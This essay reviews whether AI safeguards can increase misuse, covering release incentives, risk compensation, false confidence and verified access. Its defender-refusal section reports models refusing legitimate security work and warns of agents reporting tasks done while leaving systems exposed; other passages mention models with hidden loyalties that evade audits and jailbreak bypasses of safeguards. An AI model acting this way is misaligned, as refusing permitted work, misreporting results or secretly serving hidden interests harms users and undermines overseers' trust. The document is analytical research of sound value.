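Such tests should find crude political bias fairly easily. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider it the least worrying way to subvert a model. They worry much more about secret loyalties, which would lead a model to work for someone's interests across many situations without telling its users. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models narrow loyalties of this kind. In at least some tests, auditors who could only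 question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones.

Audits can reveal how a model behaves, but not whether its developer intended that behaviour. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who made it.

Even a perfect audit helps only people who can act on the result. Chinese users can find out without an audit that their chatbots won't discuss Tiananmen Square. Ball and Hackemann therefore also call for competition between many models, so that users can compare answers and no single company or country controls what people learn. They admit that a large market can work against this. A developer that wants access to China has to follow its censorship rules, and may apply them to everyone to avoid the expense of separate versions.

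Competition among AI developers may also offer some protection against a seizure of power. Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no general commands them all, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers dividing control of AI in the same way. It concludes that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Having ten developers provides little security if one ministry can give orders to all of them. However, having more developers also gives ordinary criminals more chances to find a poorly protected model.

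People with a libertarian outlook might see weak safeguards as an advantage. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that ways around a model's restrictions are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the private networks people use to get past internet censorship. When the developer is misusing the model, a failed safeguard may let a citizen read something the government wanted to hide.

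## Safeguards that lead to the release of more dangerous models

A well-intentioned developer can also increase misuse if a safeguard leads it to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. For example, a company might train a model that can break into hospital networks and judge it too dangerous to sell. If the company then builds a filter that stops most harmful requests and puts the model on sale, criminals who get past the filter can use a model that would otherwise have been unavailable to them.

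### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. If a model is very unsafe, even a selfish developer will not release it, because a catastrophe would cost the developer more than it could earn from the model. If a model is very safe, the developer releases it and little harm follows. The valley lies between these extremes, where releasing the model is profitable for the developer but leaves society as a whole worse off. It exists because the developer keeps much of the income while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

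The invented figures used earlier can show where the valley begins and ends. On average, 4.0 serious crimes a year succeed if the developer releases a helpful-only model, 3.0 if it releases a safeguarded one and 1.0 if it releases nothing. Releasing the helpful-only model therefore adds 3.0 crimes a year, and releasing the safeguarded one adds 2.0. Suppose either release earns the developer $100 million a year and is worth $150 million to society, including the developer's profit. Each crime costs society $100 million, of which the developer pays $40 million through lawsuits and lost customers.

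| Release | Crimes added | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 3.0 | −$20m | −$150m |
| Safeguarded model | 2.0 | $20m | −$50m |
| Model with a better safeguard | 1.0 | $60m | $50m |

This developer would keep the model to itself without a safeguard, but the first safeguard leads it to release the model, which costs society $50 million a year. The valley covers any release that adds between 1.5 and 2.5 crimes.

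A safeguard can make misuse more likely and still be worth having. The better safeguard gets the model out of the valley but leads to a release that adds one crime a year, a harm outweighed by the benefits to everyone else.

Guest and colleagues point out that regulators and the public can push a model into the valley too, if they are satisfied with a partial safeguard. The problem can also arise before release, when a developer decides whether to keep training a model that would be dangerous even inside the company. They suggest licensing, so that a body with a broader view than the developer's can block a release. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which companies would share profits above a very high level and so gain less from a risky release. They remain confident that alignment work as a whole does far more good than harm.

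### How likely an unsafeguarded release has to be

Real developers are harder to predict than the one in the table. Let *p* be the chance that the developer would have released the model without the safeguard. Expected misuse without the safeguard is then

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

If the developer is certain to release the safeguarded model, expected misuse with the safeguard is 3 crimes a year. Without the safeguard, it is 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the developer would have released the model unsafeguarded. The safeguard therefore facilitates misuse only if *p* is below two thirds. If *p* is 50 per cent, the safeguard adds 0.5 crimes a year, and if *p* is 90 per cent, it prevents 0.7.

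The two-thirds threshold for *p* equals the share of the model's added misuse that gets past the safeguard (2.0 of the 3.0 added crimes), and this holds for other figures too. A safeguard that stopped 95 per cent of the added misuse would facilitate misuse only if *p* were below 5 per cent. Even if the developer would certainly have kept the model back without it, such a safeguard would add only 0.15 crimes a year. Misuse increases most when a weak safeguard persuades a cautious developer to release a model.

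A safeguard may also make a release more likely without making it certain. If *p* is the chance of a release without the safeguard and *q* is the chance with it, the expected number of crimes with the safeguard is 1 + 2*q*, and the safeguard facilitates misuse when *p* is less than two thirds of *q*. For example, a safeguard that raised the chance of release from 40 to 70 per cent would increase expected crimes from 2.2 to 2.4, while one that raised it from 60 to 80 per cent would reduce them from 2.8 to 2.6.

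Companies often delay a model's release. If this developer would otherwise have waited six months for a much better safeguard, and would have switched to it once it was available either way, releasing early with the weak one adds at most six months of extra misuse, or 1.0 crimes. The increase is smaller if a rival was about to sell an equally capable model, because criminals would soon have had that one.

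Rivals also affect *p*. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a developer that is behind is more likely to release a model whether or not it has a safeguard, so its safeguards probably reduce misuse. Safeguards are more likely to facilitate misuse at a careful company with a comfortable lead.

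### Safety gains spent on performance

A safeguard can also affect how capable developers make a model and how widely they offer it, even if they would have released it anyway. Economists use the term risk compensation for people's tendency to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect, though there is stronger evidence of it among professional racing drivers.

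*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to companies competing to build AI. In its model, a company that wants a more capable system has to accept more risk. A breakthrough in safety research makes a system of any given capability safer, but companies can use the improvement to build something more powerful and beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this competition can cancel the entire safety gain, leaving the systems on sale as risky as before.

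The effect of a safety breakthrough depends on how much capability companies were holding back. A reckless company already builds the most capable system it can, so a breakthrough makes that system safer and the company can do little to offset the gain by adding capability. A moderately careful company has held back some capability because of the risk, and may decide to use it after the breakthrough. At careful companies, this added capability may therefore cancel out a small safety gain, but a large gain still helps.

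In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough increases total risk. This happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular mathematical rule for deciding which company wins. The model's developers think this outcome is highly unlikely in practice.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls the same conflict a "safety tax". In its model, each company divides its spending between performance and safety, and a number called θ measures how much safety falls as performance rises, with zero meaning no tax. If θ is 0.5, a company that improves its system's performance by 10 per cent without spending more on safety makes the system nearly 5 per cent less safe.

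Trammell shows that compensation can more than cancel a safety gain even without competitors. In his simplest model, outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*, and one company then chooses a level of capability *C* to maximise

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The first term is the chance of avoiding a disaster. It falls as capability rises, but more slowly if more safety work has been done. The second term is what the company gains if there is no disaster, and *k* is how much better it is to do without the system than to suffer the disaster. The company does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by releasing nothing if *S* is no greater than *k*.

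If *k* = 1, the company releases nothing when it does one unit of safety work, so there is no risk. With two units, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of disaster is 39 per cent. With four units, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance rises to 53 per cent. If it had kept its capability at 1, the extra safety work would have cut the chance to 22 per cent.

These figures assume that more capability always brings proportionally more benefit. Trammell uses aeroplanes to show what happens when it doesn't. Nobody would fly regularly if planes were as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making air travel possible. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. He expects that greater risk-taking will usually offset only part of a safety improvement, in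 part because people take time to respond to it.

One reader objected that AI companies were not holding back much, so safeguards could not make them much less cautious. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint when he wrote, but thought there was a good chance this would change. The objection is stronger for misuse than for the disasters in his model. A company would share fully in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but it suffers only part of the harm when a criminal attacks a stranger, so fear of misuse gives it less reason to hold back.

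Safety improvements could also weaken an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the main result, companies can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. This seems to imply that a technique that lowered the risk without removing it could lead two cautious companies to race.

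### The climber and the chalk

A more radical version of the argument does not depend on cautious developers. In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. Without the chalk she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

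The three philosophers think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues rest the argument on four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

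The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It doesn't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels. The paper presents the argument as a puzzle for people who find its conclusion absurd, and discusses three ways of avoiding that conclusion.

Cappelen and colleagues answer optimists who deny that failure is certain by arguing that making disasters rarer is not enough. The longer the next disaster takes to arrive, the more powerful AI will be when it happens, so safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure relies on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing harm requires a precision that causing harm does not. Using AI to improve safety might let safety keep pace with the danger on average, but the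 danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests a better case for optimism. It uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of AI systems that people can handle safely while other research makes the systems more capable. If companies develop AI twice as fast, people have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. Slowing down therefore helps safety research catch up. Unlike safeguards that lead companies to release more dangerous models, it also delays those models.

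Mitigation targets the second premise by limiting the damage that an AI failure does, as a net under a climber would limit the harm from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would have to carry out the mitigation, and that a catastrophe is harder to undo than to prevent. Mitigation might also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures both help prevent failures and limit their damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber up and give her something to grab if she fell. The handles could be a good idea even though she would fall from higher up.

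The last reply, holism, is that we should care about the whole course of events and not only the first failure. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be much worse. The paper answers that AI is less predictable than this terrorist. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and safety measures that made AI look trustworthy might attract investment and bring the final disaster closer. The paper concedes that such cases are complicated.

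Later debate has turned to a different paper, on how humanity might survive AI. In their replies to its critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their reasons for doubting alignment, one of which is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. This concern is about losing control of AI and has little to do with misuse.

### Why the climber is a poor model of misuse

The second premise is weakest when the failure is misuse. One person's misuse of a model does not stop others from misusing it or companies from building a stronger one. In the climbing analogy, by contrast, the first fall ends the climb, so its height largely determines how badly things go.

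Suppose that criminals misuse a new model each year for four years, and that the harm doubles each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8. Without a safeguard, the total harm is 15 units. A safeguard that holds for two years and then fails completely makes the first successful misuse four times as harmful, but reduces the total to 12. The safeguard would increase total harm only if an early success would have led people to stop building stronger models, or at least to protect themselves much better.

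Cappelen and colleagues discuss the possibility that only a severe failure, not a mild one, would stop companies from releasing increasingly dangerous models. They call this view somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. The view seems quite plausible for misuse, since years of AI-assisted fraud have not stopped companies from training larger models.

The first premise is also difficult to apply. If any successful misuse counts as a failure, failure is certain, but the first one happened long ago, so no new safeguard can postpone it. If only misuse that kills at least 10,000 people counts, a safeguard could still postpone the first failure, but nobody can be sure that one will ever happen.

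Even if the argument succeeded, it could show only that expected harm rises because misuse becomes more severe, as with the safeguard that leads to fewer but worse crimes. It could not show that misuse becomes more likely, since failure is certain with or without the chalk.

The third premise is more useful because evidence can help show whether safeguards cause companies to offer people more powerful models than they otherwise would.

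### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that company policy required the stricter standard for any model that had reached certain danger thresholds, or that tests had not shown to be far enough below them. The new measures were aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and included classifiers and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older standard.

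It is hard to say what *p* was for Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the stricter protections, and adopted them as a precaution. If the protections had not been ready, the company might have delayed the release. It might also have tested the model further, found it safe enough and released it under the old standard, in which case the new safeguards only reduced misuse. Or it could have changed its policy, since such policies were voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that month.

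The clearest case of safeguards leading to a release began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems and run critical software. It said it hoped to offer models this powerful to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June Anthropic judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic gave the same explanation in November for offering Claude Fable 5.2 to all users while keeping Mythos 5.2 restricted.

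By the company's account, the safeguards led to the general release, and *p* was low, at least in the short term. The right baseline is the restricted release, because approved organisations would have had the model anyway. Whether the safeguards facilitated misuse depends on how much more people could do with Fable than with the models they already had.

Handing flagged requests to a less capable model helps keep that difference small. Fable 5's flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so a criminal whose requests all go to it gains nothing from the release. Only requests that the classifiers miss can add to misuse.

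Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the individual harmful requests it was sent about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known ways round the safeguards. These results suggest that the safeguards let very little through at first, but a universal jailbreak could quickly have given many people access to the abilities Anthropic had withheld in April.

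The bypass that took Fable 5 offline in June was much less serious. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, this failure of the safeguards gave users nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though government researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them extremely strong.

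A general release can also add to misuse less directly, through distillation. Competitors can train their own model on a released model's answers to huge numbers of questions, and might then release the copy without safeguards. Anthropic therefore sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 as well. A weakness in this safeguard could matter more than one criminal's bypass, because the developer has no control over the copy.

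The argument may soon apply to more powerful models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources described debates about whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

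A company in this position is close to the edge of the valley. If it would otherwise not have released a model, a safeguard just good enough to persuade its executives to release it could do more harm than good. If the executives would have released the model anyway, as some employees feared, the same safeguard would reduce misuse. The employees were also worried largely about controlling the models, a problem that filtering users' requests would not solve.

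Unreleased models can be dangerous too. Mills notes that such models were behind some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The company's staff could still misuse it, or someone could steal it.

### Release rules that also block releases

A company that ties releases to safeguards also commits to holding back models whose safeguards are too weak, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. Counting only the releases that safeguards made possible leaves out those that the rule prevented. Governments can also intervene when safeguards are in doubt, as the US did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone.

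Suppose a developer trains ten models, each of which would add 3.0 crimes a year if released without safeguards and 2.0 if released with them. With no rule and no safeguards, the developer releases all ten, adding 30 crimes a year. Under a rule that requires safeguards, it protects and releases six models and holds back the other four, adding 12 crimes a year. The rule and the safeguards together prevent 18 crimes a year.

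A critic could reply that the rule deserves all the credit, because a developer with the rule but no safeguards would release nothing and add no crimes. Compared with that case, the safeguards are responsible for all 12. This is correct, but it assumes that a company would keep a rule that stopped it from ever selling its best models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview while it worked on safeguards that would let it sell equally powerful models, and two months later it was selling one. Without the prospect of such safeguards, it might have dropped the restriction or never adopted it. So *p* should be the chance that the company would have released the model if it had no safeguard to wait for, which is probably higher than its conduct in April suggests.

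## Safeguards that weaken other protections

A safeguard can increase misuse by weakening other protections, even when it has no effect on which models a developer releases. People who trust the safeguard may drop their other precautions, and a filter meant to block attackers may block the people trying to stop them.

### False confidence

Guest and colleagues call misplaced trust in safety work the "false sense of security" problem. The people who decide whether to release a model may mistakenly think its safeguards are good enough, and malicious users may then find a way past them. A possible example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after internet trolls got it to write abusive tweets. Partial safeguards can also mislead. If a developer trains a model not to give advice on using viruses as weapons, its managers may not notice that the model still gives such advice on other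 pathogens.

Safeguards that work now can also mislead people about future risks. If existing methods make today's models look harmless, governments may see no need to regulate more capable models, on which the same methods might fail. Guest and colleagues therefore think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released Sydney without training it to behave better. The chatbot's aggression alerted many people to the problem and did little harm. Some companies may also practise "safety-washing", doing safety work mainly to look careful.

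Leonard Dung made a similar argument in 2024. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the resulting carelessness could help misusers both inside and outside the leading AI companies.

Neither Tay nor Sydney is good evidence that safeguards increase misuse. Tay shows that a company underestimated a risk, but not that it did so because it trusted a safeguard. In Sydney's case, the lack of a safeguard at most prevented false confidence.

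The argument matters because developers rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this strategy depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten techniques each failed 10 per cent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they all failed in the same circumstances, they would fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them would add nothing. False confidence is potentially worse than the shared weaknesses that concern Dung and Mai, because adding one protection then makes another less effective.

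Suppose a company's staff review suspicious accounts and stop 90 per cent of attempted misuse. The company then adds a filter that stops 80 per cent of attempts before they reach the reviewers. If the reviewers work as carefully as before, 2 per cent get past both. If they relax and stop only 40 per cent of what reaches them, 12 per cent get past both (0.2 × 0.6), compared with 10 per cent before the company added the filter.

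A filter can increase misuse if reviewers trust it and become less careful, but how careless they would have to become depends on how much the filter stops. Suppose reviewers miss a tenth of the attempts they see when there is no filter. With a filter that stops 80 per cent of attempts, misuse rises only if they start missing more than half of what they see. With a filter that stops 20 per cent, it rises if they miss more than 12.5 per cent. False confidence is therefore most dangerous when people put a lot of trust in a weak safeguard.

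### Car safety rules

This kind of carelessness is a form of risk compensation, which economists have studied in more detail outside AI. According to Econlib, the US government in the 1960s required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and windscreens that are hard to penetrate. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these features.

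Sam Peltzman tested this in 1975 by estimating what the death rate would have been without the rules and comparing it with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant could not find any benefit. He was most confident of the finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). His data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased, a pattern he attributed to riskier driving.

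Other researchers soon challenged the statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* argues that Peltzman chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. The critic reconstructed his equations and found them unstable, which makes them a poor guide to what would have happened without the rules. Peltzman's death rates also combined cars with motorcycles, and analyzing the two separately shows a reduction in deaths.

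Later estimates of how far drivers cancelled out the benefit vary widely:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the devices seemed to "swamp" it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to better data. The rules had done a lot to reduce deaths, and there was little or no sign of riskier driving.
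- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found that riskier driving was important, though they could not measure it precisely. They expected only a modest fall in deaths from the policies of the time, but those policies included higher speed limits as well as compulsory restraints.

This research distinguishes between a safety measure's gross effect, which assumes that people behave as before, and its net effect, which includes any change in their behaviour. If 120 people would die without car safety devices and 100 would die with them if driving didn't change, the gross effect is 20 lives saved. If drivers cancel a quarter of that by taking more risks, 105 people die and the net effect is 15 lives saved. If they cancel all of it, 120 people die and the net effect is zero.

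The safety rules would have facilitated harm only if drivers had responded by taking enough extra risk to more than cancel the benefit. Even Peltzman's main result was no change in the total death rate, not an increase. His finding about pedestrians is closer to facilitation, because it suggests that the rules moved some of the danger from people in cars to people outside them. An AI safeguard could similarly reduce one kind of misuse and increase another.

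### Child-resistant caps

The best-known evidence that a safety measure did more harm than good comes from child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required them for aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined the trend in child poisonings after the caps appeared and found no significant fall in poisonings from aspirin, but an increase in poisonings from painkillers generally.

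According to Viscusi's 1984 paper, quoted in the blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, painkillers poisoned 1.1 in every 1,000 children under five in 1971 and 1.5 in every 1,000 in 1980. Growing sales explained only part of the rise. Viscusi attributed the other 47 per cent, about 0.2 poisonings per 1,000 children, to a "lulling effect". His later paper, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, suggests that some parents left the new safety caps off, and that parents became less careful with similar products that had ordinary caps, so those products poisoned more children.

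Public health figures are very different. The CDC, the US public health agency, reported that cases of children swallowing aspirin or aspirin substitutes had fallen by 65 per cent since the safety packaging law. Deaths among under-fives fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Emergency visits for products the law did not cover hardly changed, rising from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000 young children. But that category includes much more than painkillers, so it could hide the increase Viscusi described.

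These findings are hard to reconcile, partly because aspirin substitutes are painkillers too. The CDC compared the years before and after the law, so its figures include the effects of anything else that changed, such as how much aspirin parents bought. Viscusi tried to separate the caps' effect from other influences, but his conclusion depends on whether he estimated the earlier trend correctly.

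Later research mostly supports the caps. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, reports that child-resistant packaging reduced fatal medicine poisonings among children under five by nearly 45 per cent. According to *Chasing red herrings*, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission credit the packaging law with saving more than 900 children, and a systematic review linked the packaging to lower child mortality.

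However, *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* cites earlier research showing that some adults are careless in the way Viscusi suspected, leaving safety packs of laundry capsules open and within children's reach. More than half of child poisonings still involve substances in packaging that meets the safety standard, according to the review. Most dangerous products may now come in such packaging, so this figure doesn't show that the packaging is useless.

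### What the precedents suggest about AI

The studies of cars and caps make it plausible that people will become somewhat less careful when AI companies add safeguards. They give little reason to expect this to cancel the safeguards' whole benefit, but carelessness could do more harm with AI. A criminal may notice that a company has cut back its monitoring and take advantage, whereas toddlers do not study a cap for weaknesses. A regulator or AI company that relaxes also leaves most of the danger to other people, unlike drivers, who risk their own lives by driving fast.

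Viscusi's findings about ordinary caps may be the most relevant to AI. Good safeguards on a few popular chatbots could persuade a laboratory or a government that AI in general is under control, including open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The chatbots' safeguards would then have facilitated any extra misuse of those models that resulted, even if none of the misusers had used the chatbots. A study of only the safeguarded chatbots would not detect this misuse.

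Some of this false confidence is avoidable. Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk models, because auditors have less to gain from a favourable verdict than developers do. They also want researchers to say whether a technique is likely to keep working on more capable models. Developers should keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model they have misjudged, which they lose if they publish its weights.

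### Models that refuse defenders

AI safeguards can hinder people who protect computer systems. After a break-in, defenders may need to know how a piece of malicious software works and how it survives a restart. Someone who wanted to reuse the software would want the same information, so a safeguard that withholds it from attackers can also withhold it from defenders.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI measured how often AI models refuse such requests. They collected 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional hackers. Each exchange was a single request and a reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Every request came from a defender, so none of the refusals stopped an attacker.

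The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. But the words alone did not predict refusals well. A program that used only such words and claims of authorisation to predict refusals scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one,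 and many defensive requests resemble harmful ones.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6 per cent of those in which they didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and left the technical requests unchanged, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make them falsely.

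*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a blog post about the research, describes the 12.2 per cent as outright refusals. The paper's definition of refusal also includes replies that deflect the request or are too vague to act on. The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for typical phrases, then checked 200 replies by hand. The search counted 50 per cent of this sample as refusals, but the human judges counted only 35 per cent.

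The overall rate could still be roughly right despite that check. The sample contained a far higher share of refusals than the full set, so it probably wasn't a simple random sample. The reported figures imply that about 35 of the 100 replies the search flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. If those error rates hold for the full set, the false alarms and missed refusals roughly cancel out, and the true rate is still about 12 per cent. The rates for individual tasks could be further off.

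The study provides weaker evidence about the consequences of refusals. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, but they report no result, so we don't know whether refusals caused any team to lose a system. They also collected no data on attackers. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals don't hinder attackers, who can bypass a model's safeguards or use a model without any. Some attackers can, but others may lack the skill, and some defenders can also switch models unless their employers forbid it.

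More recent complaints suggest that newer safeguards still stop legitimate work, though they don't establish how often. In April 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to block security researchers' work that it had accepted days earlier. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a researcher's similar experience when he asked the tool to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common program for managing code.

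### When blocking defenders raises misuse

A safeguard that hinders both sides facilitates misuse if it harms defence more than it harms attack. In the formula for expected misuse, defenders affect the chance that an attempt succeeds:

chance of success = chance of getting in × (1 − share intercepted)

Suppose people attempt 100 attacks with a model's help, again with invented numbers. Without the safeguard, 4.0 per cent of the attackers get in, and defenders using the same model intercept half of them before they do damage, leaving 2.0 successful attacks. With the safeguard, the share who get in falls only to 3.9 per cent, because most attackers already have another model that works nearly as well. But the safeguard also blocks many of the defenders' requests, so they intercept only 40 per cent. Successful attacks rise to 2.34 (3.9 × 0.6), an increase of 17 per cent.

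To make up for that loss of interception, the safeguard would have to reduce the share of attackers who get in to 3.3 per cent. If it reduced the share to 3.0 per cent, there would be only 1.8 successful attacks, and the safeguard would be worth having despite the harm to defenders. Losing interception does more harm when defenders are good at it. If they had intercepted 90 per cent of intruders and the safeguard reduced this to 80 per cent, successful attacks would nearly double, from 0.40 to 0.78.

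The Scale AI figures give a rough idea of whether losses of this size are realistic. If defenders could intercept nobody without the model, and refusals reduced their interceptions proportionately, a refusal rate of 12.2 per cent would lower interception from 50 to about 44 per cent. To offset this, the safeguard would have to keep out about 11 per cent of the attackers who would otherwise have got in. The real loss is probably smaller, since defenders can reword a request, ask another model or do the work by hand.

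Defenders who rely on AI agents may have fewer alternatives when a model refuses a step. Campbell and colleagues warn that the agent may be unable to ask a person for help. It could then leave the system exposed and still report that it had finished the job.

### Verified access for defenders

The usual reply is that developers can loosen the safeguards for defenders whose identity and purpose they have checked. This addresses the problem with claims of authorisation, because passing an identity check is harder than typing that one has permission. Campbell and colleagues also want permission to be something a system can verify rather than a sentence in the request.

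OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a programme in February. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company later began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. It also trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often and can help people analyse compiled software without its source code. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 and a cyber version, it still expected most defenders to use the standard model.

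Anthropic's filters block requests for activities that it treats as almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and for activities that also have legitimate uses, such as exploiting a software flaw. Approved users can get permission for the second kind, but the standard application process does not unlock the first. Anthropic now has three levels of access. The lowest covers malware analysis and incident response, two of the tasks that the 2024 models often refused, and the next covers authorised attempts to break into a system to test its security. Applicants have to prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have suitable security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level.

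Some of these programmes have grown quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, began with about 50 participants. The 150 new participants include power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Enrolment figures are a poor guide to how many attacks the participants prevent or how many honest applicants the companies reject.

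Even a small number of approved defenders can protect many people. If the makers of popular software find and repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that have never heard of verified access. Verified-access programmes do less for a small hospital that is under attack now and has not applied, because it cannot wait for approval.

Verified access also gives attackers a new target, because someone who steals an approved account or works for an approved organisation can use a model that refuses less. In the invented example, verified access might let defenders intercept half of all intruders again. But if stolen accounts raised the share of attackers who get in from 3.9 back to 4.0 per cent, there would be 2.0 successful attacks, the same number as with no safeguard.

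## What studies of AI-assisted misuse show

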